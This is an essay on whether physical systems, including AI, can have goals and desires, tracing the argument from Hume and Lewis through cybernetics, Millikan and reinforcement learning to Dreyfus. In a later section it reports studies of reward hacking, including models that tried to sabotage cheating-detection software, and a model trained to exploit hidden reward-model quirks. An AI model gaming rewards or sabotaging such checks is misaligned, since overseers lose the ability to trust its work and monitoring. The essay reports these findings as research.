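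Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition each time, we can nearly always find one with the right probability, but we have no reason to call it the proposition that rain is good. Hájek and Pettit respond that some established theories of ethics do make "good" or "right" depend on a person's state of mind. For example, many consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's own probabilities. A theory on which "good" means "I approve of it" would also work, but then two people arguing about whether rain is good seem to be merely describing themselves. Hájek and Pettit don't find this objection decisive, because people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that someone has made a mistake.

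I find Bradley and List's reply in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009) the most persuasive, because they question invariance itself. They first show that the thesis and invariance are consistent if we keep plain facts and evaluative facts apart, so that learning a plain fact never changes the probability of an evaluative one. But the neighbour's remark links the rain to its goodness, which gives the gardener good reason to change her mind when she hears the rain. The rain alone makes the remark true, so the remark is no longer evidence that the flower beds need water. If so, invariance fails in exactly the cases where Lewis needs it.

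*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2016) shows that Lewis was not entitled to assume invariance, because it conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory he was using. In that theory, the value of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news of it would be, and something you already know is not news. This does not rescue the simple thesis, because the paper also refutes, without assuming invariance, every version of it that has only two levels of goodness.

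Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already suggested instead that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected* goodness, which is the average of how good it might turn out to be, weighted by probability. Broome shows that this is consistent with decision theory and thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. Both can, because two quantities can match without being the same thing. The gardener's desire for rain might be one state and her estimate of its goodness another, even if the two would always match in a perfectly rational gardener.

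Lewis's theorem refutes one simple formula but doesn't settle the larger dispute. Smith and Lewis had hoped to show that no belief could be a desire, but neither of their arguments quite shows this.

### Wanting as predicting

Another account brings belief and desire together without appealing to goodness. According to predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience and philosophy, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch between the prediction and the input it receives. It can do this by revising the prediction, which is roughly what happens in perception, or by acting so that the prediction comes true. In *Beyond Desire? Agency, Choice, and the Predictive Mind* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark defends the idea that we can understand desires as predictions of this kind.

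On this theory, when someone reaches for a cup, her brain predicts the sensations her arm would produce if it were already moving. The prediction is false at first, because the arm is still. But the brain gives little weight to the signals that the arm is still, so the prediction stays in place, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is true. The prediction describes an arm in motion and includes nothing about what would be good or what she ought to do.

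The philosopher Colin Klein, in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018), presses an objection to predictive coding known as the dark room problem. If a creature only reduces the mismatch between prediction and sensation, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in the room will surprise it. Defenders usually reply that a creature like us also predicts that it will be fed and warm, so the room becomes very surprising after a day or so. Klein thinks that the problem is serious and that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or would require impossible amounts of computation.

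In *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020), the psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press object that a single principle of reducing mismatch leaves important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained. The difference between belief and desire shows why. Suppose a hiker has run out of water and knows she won't reach a stream before morning. She wants a drink now, but she is quite sure she won't have one. If wanting a drink is predicting one, she predicts both that she will drink and that she won't.

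A defender of Clark can reply that the two predictions are at different levels in the brain or have different weights. The theory then needs some predictions that change in response to evidence and others that persist until action makes them true, which are nearly Smith's definitions of belief and desire. The hiker example shows that the theory still needs the distinction between these two roles, though it doesn't refute the theory. The theory adds a detailed proposal about how a plain description could come to act as a desire.

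### Wanting without special content

If Smith or Clark is right, the second half of premise 2 is false in the sense the gap argument needs. No purpose follows from a description, so nobody can deduce from the word "butter" that anyone is to buy butter. But the shopper uses the list to guide what he buys, without deducing his purpose from it. In the same way, a system could contain only descriptions and still have a desire, provided that one of the descriptions stays in place when the world fails to match it and guides what the system does until the world matches. The system would then have a goal itself, which is more than knowing about somebody else's.

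Philosophers still disagree about how desires differ from beliefs. Smith, looking back in 2024 on *The Moral Problem*, still thought that Hume was right about motivation. But Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, count among the dogmas that deserve scrutiny the ideas that desires are motivational states and that the world should conform to them. The main rival view, they say, is that desires are positive evaluations.

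People who hold that rival view would resist the conclusion about premise 2. Stampe and Graham Oddie both think that to desire something is for it to appear good, much as a face can appear familiar. Since an appearance is not a belief, Lewis's proof doesn't apply to their view. On their view, a system that represented only plain facts would want nothing, because nothing would appear good to it. The *Desire* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that rats seem to want to get away from cats without representing anything as good. Some human action doesn't fit the view easily either. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything intentionally unless he sees something desirable in it.

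Galen Strawson would also object, but because he thinks that desire requires consciousness and has more to do with pleasure and displeasure than with action. On his view, a being who could feel but never act might still want things. If he is right, a description cannot become a desire just by guiding behaviour. Whether a machine could want anything would then depend on whether it could feel, which is a hard question but a separate one from the is/ought gap.

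The objection that would most help the gap argument comes from philosophers who think that direction of fit is itself normative. Anscombe's example does depend on which man has made a *mistake*. Nick Zangwill holds that a state is a desire partly because it makes it rational to intend to bring about the thing desired. On such a view, "the sister wants the window open" is partly normative, and we could not deduce it from any description of what goes on inside her.

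Sobel and Copp doubt that this can work. If the proposed norm is that a belief ought to be held only when it is true, while a desire may be held when it is not yet satisfied, then we must already know how truth differs from satisfaction, which is just the difference between belief and desire. If the norms instead connect beliefs and desires to perceptions, the example of the driver and her puddles raises the same problem as before. Even if Zangwill is right, his view applies to brains as much as to computers. A complete description of the sister's neurons would not entail that she wants anything, yet she wants the window open. The gap argument would still have to explain why a machine can't be in the same position.

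## What makes a physical state a goal

What about the sister's neurons makes it true that she wants the window open? If we knew, we could check whether a machine can have the same features. Engineers faced this question during the Second World War while building weapons that steered themselves.

### Purpose as feedback

A torpedo that homes in on a ship turns toward whichever side the ship is on. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that such a machine has a purpose of its own, as well as the purpose people have for it. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology", meaning the study of purposes, in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). By 1943 the word had a bad reputation because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one.

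The paper explains how a physical state can be a goal using negative feedback, an idea from engineering. A system has negative feedback when the distance between where it is and where it is heading controls what it does next. The torpedo is heading for contact with the ship, and signals from the ship keep correcting its course. A clock has no final condition to reach, although a clockmaker designed it for a purpose. Someone can fire a gun for a purpose or at random.

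Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the same idea applies to people. When we pick up a glass of water, we choose the purpose, and our muscles carry it out without our commanding each one. Patients with a diseased cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, swing the hand further and further off course as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects misses a moving light in much the same way. They therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

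The feedback definition refers only to distances, signals and corrections. It doesn't require that sinking the ship be good, or that anyone ought to sink it. If the definition is right, we can tell the torpedo's purpose from a description of how it works, and the half of premise 2 about purposes is false.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost every step of the 1943 paper's argument. That paper had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so even a motionless object "behaves" when other things move around it. Taylor also suspected that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also makes a loud noise and frightens the fish, and perhaps we call the hit its goal only because that is what navies want.

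Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. One of their points, recounted in *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024), was that a weapon may home in on innocent victims although its designer never intended this. Whatever the navy intends, the torpedo corrects its course to reach the ship, not to frighten the fish. So the goal seems to depend on how the machine is organised rather than on what people want from it.

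A harder problem is that objects too simple to have goals can behave as if they had them. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who developed the feedback idea, looked for two signs of goal-directed behaviour. It is plastic, meaning it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning it makes up for disturbances. A falcon chasing its prey passes both tests, but Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl does too. It rolls to the bottom from wherever we drop it, and rolls back if we nudge it.

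Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band. Gravity and the local temperature, which changes the length of the band, both affect how it swings, but no one would think this gives the pendulum a goal. A steel pendulum above a magnet would pass even if we required two independent forces that restore the system to its state. Nagel later required that the system's own structure, and not the laws of nature alone, keep the forces in balance. The marble passes this test too, since it would stop returning to the bottom if we smashed the bowl.

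Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to do without values. If that is right, we can't say what a system's purpose is without saying something about what is good, which would support the gap argument. But the marble and the pendulums support only the weaker conclusion that plasticity, persistence and a balance of forces are not enough. The missing ingredient might be a value, or it might be something inside the system that stands for the outcome, which the marble and the pendulums also lack.

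### The missing mouse

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole with no mouse inside, a case that makes an inner state look like the better candidate. According to the 1943 paper, purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time to direct it. A mouse that doesn't exist sends no signals, so the cat would have no purpose. People who search for a lost city that never existed would have no purpose either.

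Tugby shows the difficulty of saying instead that the cat is waiting for a mouse because it *would* catch one if one appeared. Suppose the cat prefers salmon, and its owner would hand it some just as the mouse came out. Then the cat would not catch the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help if the phrase covers anything that might save the mouse, because the definition then means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. Scheffler also noticed that the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so this test wrongly implies that it is waiting for cream as well.

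A simpler answer is that the cat's brain represents a caught mouse, and this representation keeps the cat at the hole. The representation can exist even if there is no mouse. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, develops an account of this kind from Michael Smith's work on desire. On this account, a goal is a single representation that determines both how the creature selects its behaviour and what would count as success. The cat's goal explains why it crouches quietly. Cream might please the cat, and might even distract it from the hole, but getting it wouldn't count as success.

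Tugby finds it hard to see how very simple systems could literally have inner representations, and this seems right about some of them. A torpedo that turns towards the sound of an engine may contain nothing that stands for a hit, and perhaps we should accept that it has feedback without a goal. But a cat that represents a caught mouse while waiting at a mousehole could also represent one in a memory or a dream. We still need to know why the representation at the mousehole is a goal when the one in the dream is not.

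### Simon on "should"

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, described one way a representation of success can select behaviour. Simon thought that designers such as engineers and architects could reason about how things ought to be using ordinary logic and mathematics, without a special logic for the word "should".

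One of his examples is choosing a diet. The designer can decide how much of each food to buy but can't change the prices or the nutrients. She has constraints, such as a minimum amount of protein, and a function to maximise or minimise, such as cost. Suppose a portion of lentils costs 20 pence and contains 10 grams of protein, while a portion of cheese costs 50 pence and contains 15 grams. The cheapest way to get 60 grams is to eat six portions of lentils, for £1.20. If she doesn't want that many lentils and sets a limit of three portions, the cheapest option is three portions of lentils and two of cheese, for £1.60.

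Each answer is a fact of arithmetic. According to Simon, we treat the constraints and the function as if they were additional laws of nature. We work out what the designer would buy in a world that obeyed all these laws, and conclude that she should buy it. The question "What should I do?" has become "Which action gives this function its highest value?", which a computer can answer without the word "should".

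Part of the "ought" enters before the arithmetic, when somebody decides that low cost matters and that six portions of lentils are too many. The rest enters in the last step, which moves from what the designer *would* buy to what she *should* buy. If she doesn't care about cost, the arithmetic is still correct, but it gives her no reason to buy lentils. Simon therefore hasn't derived an "ought" from an "is", and someone could use the same method to plan a burglary.

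In a machine, though, the last step can be an action rather than an inference. If we connect the calculation to a printer, we get a report on cheap diets, but if we connect it to a grocery's ordering system, we get a delivery of lentils. The numbers are the same in both cases, much as the shopper and the detective could carry identical lists. Real problems rarely have such a clear best answer, and Simon thought designers usually settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. That changes the test for success, but the result of the test still affects what happens only if we connect it to something that acts.

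### What gives a state its job

Someone connected the grocery calculation to the ordering system, but no one designed the cat's wiring. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan offered an explanation that begins with biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood, not making noise. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it.

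Millikan applies this to representations by looking at the systems that use them. Those systems can do their jobs in the normal way only if the descriptive representations they use match the world. A directive representation's job is to guide the systems that use it until the world matches it. The cat's state at the mousehole is directive because states like it helped earlier cats survive by leading them to catch mice. A dream about a mouse may have some other function, or none. This also explains why the tennis player's nervous belief isn't a desire to double-fault.

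A trait can have a function even if we have no reason to want it to succeed. The hooks on a tapeworm's head, for example, have the function of holding on to somebody's gut. "Function" can sound normative because we say that a heart is "supposed to" pump, but saying that the hooks are "supposed to" hold on is a claim about why tapeworms have them. Millikan's account also excludes Bedau's marble without mentioning values, because no earlier marbles left descendants by rolling to the bottom of bowls. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, including some things that shorten the animal's life, which answers a defender of Bedau who might say that it favours whatever is good for an animal.

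Philosophers have raised two other objections. The first is that a state's history may not settle which goal it has. Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them, and this fed earlier frogs because most of those things were flies. The frog's goal could be to catch flies, food, or small dark moving things, and Millikan's critics doubt that the history favours one of these, since it includes all three. Millikan answers that the goal depends on why the snapping helped, and it helped because the things the frogs caught were food. That seems reasonable for frogs, but the explanation may be harder to find for a human ambition such as becoming a pianist.

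The other objection is that a thing's history seems irrelevant to whether it has goals. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact duplicate of the cat, the duplicate would crouch at mouseholes too. On Millikan's account it would have no goals, because nothing in it would have a history of selection. She accepts this. People who find it absurd usually prefer an account like Smith's, which is based only on what a state does now. Trained computer programs tend to satisfy both kinds of account, because training keeps the settings that worked and changes those that didn't.

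In a 1995 paper, Millikan argued that the simplest representations describe and direct at once. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call's function is to bring them over, which normally benefits them only if there is food. A chick can respond by running to her, without combining a belief that food is there with a desire to eat. Similarly, someone who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" to a child who is doing so both describes a custom and tells the child to stop.

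Millikan thought that separate beliefs and desires came later, in animals that could store facts with no immediate use and goals with no immediate means, and then combine them. If she was right, descriptions and purposes started out as one thing, and the gap argument is mistaken in its premise that a mind starts with descriptions and has to get purposes from somewhere else.

### One signal with two jobs

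A simple mathematical game shows how a signal can both describe and direct before anyone has separated facts from orders. David Lewis introduced games of this kind in his 1969 book *Convention*. Suppose a monkey on lookout can see whether a leopard or an eagle is coming, and a second monkey on the ground cannot. The right response is to climb a tree for a leopard and hide in the bushes for an eagle. The two predators are equally likely. Both monkeys get a payoff of 1 if the second monkey responds correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

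| | Listener climbs | Listener hides |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1 | 0 |
| Eagle | 0 | 1 |

The lookout can make two sounds, a bark and a cough, which at first mean nothing. It can bark or cough at each predator, so it has four strategies. The listener can climb or hide at each sound, so it also has four, which makes 16 combinations. In 12 of them, either the lookout makes the same sound for both predators or the listener responds to both sounds in the same way, so the listener is right half the time. In the other four, the lookout makes a different sound for each predator and the listener responds differently to each sound. The listener is always right in two of these and always wrong in the other two, because it matches each sound to the wrong predator.

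Suppose they settle on one of these last two, in which the lookout barks at leopards and the listener climbs when it hears a bark. Neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. We can now infer from the bark that a leopard is coming, because the lookout never barks at anything else, and that the listener will climb. In this game, "There is a leopard" and "Climb!" are therefore equally good translations of the bark.

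The monkeys don't have to understand any of this. Suppose they begin by acting at random and become more likely to repeat whatever has just been rewarded. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that such learning leads to perfect signalling with probability one in this simplest game. The directive half of the bark's meaning then comes from a history of rewards, without anyone adding an "ought".

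We can separate the two jobs by changing the game. Suppose that half the time the listener is already in a tree when the leopard comes and should stay there, but the lookout can't see where the listener is. A bark still guarantees that there is a leopard, but it no longer determines what the listener will do, so "There is a leopard" is now the better translation. Suppose instead that lions also hunt the monkeys, the lookout barks at both cats, and climbing is the right response to either. A bark then guarantees that the listener will climb, but not which cat is coming, so "Climb!" is the better translation.

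Simon Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, built on Lewis's suggestion that a signal functions as a report if the listener has to work out what to do, and as an order if the lookout has already worked it out. Huttegger added this deliberation to the game and studied how populations of players evolve in it.

Kevin Zollman (2011), in *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games*, separated reports from orders by adding more players. We can imagine a lookout with two listeners who must do opposite things, one climbing when the other hides. The lookout could send both listeners the same sound, one for leopards and another for eagles, and let each respond in its own way, in which case the sounds would be reports. The sounds would be orders if the lookout instead sent each listener a different one, with a bark making whoever heard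 it climb and a cough making them hide. Only the pattern of use differs between the two cases, since the animals and their payoffs are the same.

A bark that makes a monkey climb is still very different from Ana's wish to give up smoking, which she can keep for years and act on in ways she has never tried before. To get closer to a wish like hers, we need systems that learn what leads to what.

### Reward, value and desire

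In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It learns to act in ways that earn as much total reward as possible over time. To do this, it usually estimates the *value* of each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

Imagine a robot in a corridor of three rooms with a charging point at the end. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The room next to the charger then has a value of 1, the middle room 0.9 and the furthest room 0.81. The robot doesn't know this at first. It starts with estimates of zero and corrects them after each move by the rule

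V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimate for the room it has just left, r is the reward it received, V(s′) is the estimate for the place it has reached, γ is the 0.9 and α sets the size of the correction. With α at one half, the robot's first trip raises its estimate for the last room from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip, its estimate for the middle room rises to 0.225, although it has never received a reward on leaving that room.

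The part in square brackets is the difference between what happened and what the robot expected. Brains seem to compute something similar. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal always came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead.

A value estimate is a prediction, so it can be true or false, like a weather forecast. But the robot also moves to whichever room has the higher estimate, so the same number both predicts reward and steers the robot towards it. This looks like the two-in-one representation that Millikan found in the hen's call.

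The philosopher Timothy Schroeder based his theory of desire on this kind of learning in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are action, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder thought that only reward makes something a desire. On his theory, wanting your daughter to do well at school is, roughly, your brain treating the thought that she is doing well as a reward, which contributes to the signal the brain learns from. You will usually also feel pleased and help with her homework, but these are effects of the desire. This helps explain how people can want things they can't influence, such as sunshine on Saturday.

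One objection is that wanting something doesn't seem to depend on still being able to learn from rewards. If an injury destroyed someone's ability to learn from rewards overnight and left everything else intact, she would presumably still want her morning coffee. Schroeder can reply that Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine and also makes it hard for patients to start moving, so learning from reward and being moved to act may not be neatly separable in human brains. But other creatures or machines might work differently.

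The objection matters for machines because engineers often turn off a program's learning after training. On Schroeder's theory, a program with no reward system left would have no desires, even if it seemed to be trying hard to win at chess.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin instead compared what reinforcement learning and supervised learning produce. In supervised learning, a program learns to give the right output for each input, such as the label "hedgehog" for a photograph. The label doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but a robot's move changes what it faces next, and reinforcement learning favours moves that lead to good results later. Butlin concluded that reinforcement learning produces agents, while supervised learning just produces better outputs.

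Butlin went further in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023). Some programs use a model of their surroundings to simulate sequences of actions before choosing one, and he thinks it reasonable to say that such programs act for reasons. They choose an action because they represent it as leading to a certain result, much as the cat stays at the hole because of what it represents.

### Rewards are not goals

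A program trained on a reward may not have that reward as its goal. Castelfranchi argues in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* that the function of a behaviour is an effect that reinforces or selects it, and that the creature usually neither intends nor understands this effect. People like sweet things partly because sugar kept their ancestors alive, but they don't eat cake in order to survive.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a clear case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program on a video game in which a character runs through obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the character often ran past it to the end. The program had learned to head right, which had worked just as well as seeking the coin during training.

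Even the same reward for the same behaviour can produce different systems. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained language models at the company Anthropic on programming tasks in which cheating could earn full marks. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of attempts at one test, a model tried to sabotage software for detecting such cheating. When the researchers repeated the training with instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The effect of the training seems to have depended on how the models interpreted their cheating as well as on the reward it earned.

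So we can't find out what a trained system aims at by reading the reward function. This is a problem for engineers, but it also means that a machine's goals need not be copies of what its programmers wrote.

### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can also look inside a trained network for a state that works as a goal. Such a state should represent an outcome before it happens, and changing the state should change what the system pursues.

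A 2023 study by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, describes a case similar to Scheffler's mousehole. The researchers examined a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese, and found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. By altering the activity in these channels, they could often send the mouse towards a square with no cheese on it. The mouse was then pursuing cheese that didn't exist, and the researchers could identify the states that sent it there. Their control was only partial, and the network also had other tendencies, such as heading for the corner where the cheese had usually been in training.

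*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network forms whole plans when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. A careless push can trap a box in a corner for good, so planning ahead helps. Nobody had programmed the network to plan. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from its internal activity which way it would later push a box from each square. The probes could identify routes before the network followed them, and the researchers could steer the network along a different route by writing that route into its activity. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect if it was planning.

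Language models offer a shorter-lived example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The features represented an ending the model hadn't written yet, and the model chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

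Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a longer-lasting aim in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks in the programs that score language models' answers, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate in them, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about. It was already aiming at something like high scores, and the descriptions showed it how to get them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that descriptions can have nothing to do with purposes. Four teams of researchers then tried to find out what the model was aiming at without being told. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed.

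These experiments don't show that language models pursue their goals single-mindedly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make full use of their abilities on tasks such as measuring blocks and building the tallest tower possible. They first tested each skill separately to estimate how well a model would do if it made full use of its skills. Most models fell short of that estimate, but people often fall short of their abilities too, and we don't conclude that they have no goals.

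In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine the assumptions behind behavioural tests and internal probes, and conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Biologists face a similar worry. *Goal attributions in biology* considers whether statements that attribute goals to living things are literally true, reflect a human bias, or are just a useful way of thinking.

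Bedau had already given good reasons to doubt that goals depend on an observer's interest. There are surely organisms that no human will ever discover, and they still have goals. Nor does a marble acquire a goal when somebody takes an interest in it. The experiments with altered networks give another reason, because anyone who thinks the "rabbit" features are a plan can predict what will happen when researchers replace them with "green", and that prediction could have failed. Rajcic and Søgaard may still be right that there is no single scale for measuring how goal-directed a system is, but a system can have goals without such a scale, just as people can be ill although there is no single scale for health.

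### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has negative feedback, since it turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Unlike the marble, it also has a dial whose position stands for a temperature that the room may not have. If the boiler breaks, the dial still stands for 20 degrees, and the thermostat keeps trying to switch the boiler on. So it passes a simple version of the missing-mouse test. But it can respond to a cold room in only one way, and it can't discover another. Because it doesn't learn, it has no desires on Schroeder's theory and isn't the kind of agent that Butlin describes. We can say that it has a goal in a very thin sense, or we can decline to use the word "goal" for something so simple. The choice matters little as long as we don't infer that the thermostat minds the cold.

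A chess program is a much better candidate for having a goal. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its network estimates how the game will turn out from a given position. The program uses these estimates to search through possible moves and replies, then plays the move that comes out best. It can work towards a checkmate that may never happen, and if its opponent blocks one route, it looks for another. AlphaZero therefore meets Wiegman's two conditions, and Butlin counts this kind of forward search as acting for reasons.

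AlphaZero also shows how little has to change to turn a description into part of a goal. Chess broadcasts often show a bar beside the board that estimates who is winning. The estimate can come from a network like AlphaZero's, and for viewers it is only a report. It becomes part of a goal when a program uses it to choose moves, because it then affects what happens on the board.

Language models are harder to judge because their training has several stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in existing text, and its guess doesn't affect which word comes next. This is like labelling photographs, so on Butlin's account it doesn't make the model an agent. Companies then usually train the model further by reinforcement, increasingly on tasks with many steps, such as repairing software, where its early actions affect what it faces later. After this training, Butlin's reason for denying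 that the model is an agent no longer applies.

Even so, we can't safely name a single thing that a language model wants. It may have lasting tendencies from training, like the one that led a model to put chocolate in recipes, and aims that last only for a task, like ending a line with "rabbit". Suppose Ana asks a model to plan her first week without cigarettes. If some internal state represents a finished plan, guides the model's choice of suggestions and keeps it working until every day is covered, the model has a goal in the same sense that the cat does. The goal is modest and may disappear when the conversation ends. Critics who think that real goals grow out of a creature's own needs will say that the model has only borrowed this one from Ana or from the people who trained it.

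## The argument from needs and care

Critics who think real goals grow out of a creature's own needs seldom appeal to Hume. They argue instead that nothing matters to a machine, so it could never understand why things matter to us. This may be the best case for the gap argument's conclusion, because these critics try to identify what a machine lacks, while Hume's law only rules out inferring an "ought" from an "is".

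### Needs that have no object yet

Suppose Ana is restless after dinner on her tenth evening without cigarettes. She tries tea, then a walk, then a bath, but the restlessness goes away only when she phones her sister from the balcony. She now thinks she had been missing ten minutes outside talking to someone.

Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that we generally don't know at first what we need. On his account, we search until something satisfies us and then see it as what we needed all along, which hides that the need had no definite object before. His example is a man who falls in love. The man didn't need that particular woman before he met her, but afterwards he thinks he had always needed her.

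On this account, needs are essential to intelligence because they determine what is relevant. A knife means one thing in a kitchen, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. A program has to identify the setting before it can interpret the knife, but it can identify the setting only from other objects, whose meaning depends on some wider setting. A programmer who writes rules for each setting therefore faces a regress. Dreyfus thought people avoid it because they are always in a situation already organised by their tasks and needs. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of the book, he contrasts a home, where what we need lies around us, with an indexed filing cabinet.

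An engineer might answer by giving the computer a list of objectives, each with a number for how much it counts. Dreyfus thought this misdescribes how things matter to us, because it treats importance as one more property of an object, like its colour or hardness. Ana notices the drawer under the coats because she wants what is in it; she doesn't see it first and then look up how much it matters. Dreyfus wrote that a machine has to consult its table of objectives at set intervals, whereas a person's concerns shape her experience the whole time.

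Dreyfus thus rejected an assumption behind the gap argument, that a mind first collects neutral facts and then has to find purposes to add to them. He thought computers are in that position but people never are.

He concludes that nobody can program such needs, because a digital machine only passes through a series of determinate states. But something with determinate parts can represent something indeterminate. The numbers in a weather program's memory are exact, yet they can represent that it may or may not rain. A machine could similarly represent that Ana wants something, that she doesn't yet know what, and that a phone call is worth trying. And if there is no fact about what she needs until she finds it, her sister can't know it beforehand either. The complaint about set intervals is also weaker now, because a robot trained by reinforcement uses its value estimates at every move, and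 training can change which features of its surroundings it responds to.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. Papert was criticizing Dreyfus's earlier work, but his complaint also applies to this step of the 1972 argument.

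Dreyfus returned to the subject in a 2007 paper, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*. He took much of his account of everyday life from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. By then some engineers had tried to do without stored descriptions. Rodney Brooks, for example, had built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their sensors. Dreyfus approved but pointed out that the robots responded only to features their designers had chosen and couldn't learn that something new had become relevant. He saw more promise in Walter Freeman's work on how a rabbit's brain activity changes as it learns which smells matter. Even so, he concluded that a program with our sense of relevance would need a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains.

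### Motives, shame and a white rat

The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared human and machine motives in *The Imitation of Man by Machine* (1963). He wrote that human thinking is part of a process of growth, never entirely loses its tie to feelings, and nearly always serves several motives at once. A father playing chess with his daughter may want to win and also want her to enjoy the game enough to play again, while the chess programs of the time had at most the goal of winning.

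Neisser was writing when many people were looking for something that machines could not take over. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* describes how, in that decade, people came to see emotions and feelings, rather than intelligence, as the essence of humanity. This is a reason to ask exactly what feelings are supposed to contribute, though it doesn't make Neisser wrong.

Simon tried to answer that question in 1967. He admitted that most programs had a single top-level goal, and he proposed two mechanisms to change this. One ends work on a goal so that it doesn't occupy the processor forever. The other interrupts the work when something urgent happens. Simon thought that emotion interrupts people in this way, as when someone adding up a bill smells smoke and stops.

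Dreyfus objected that our concerns guide our thinking from the start rather than only interrupting it. He seems right about the father, whose wish for his daughter to enjoy herself may affect every move he makes. But a program can also weigh several aims each time it chooses, as Simon's diet planner weighed protein against cost. So having many motives is no great obstacle for machines. Neisser's contrast then rests only on the suspicion that none of these aims matters *to the program*.

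The American philosopher John Haugeland built an argument on this suspicion in his essay *Understanding Natural Language*. He complained that computers "don't give a damn", according to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay. He thought this would stop them from understanding even ordinary stories.

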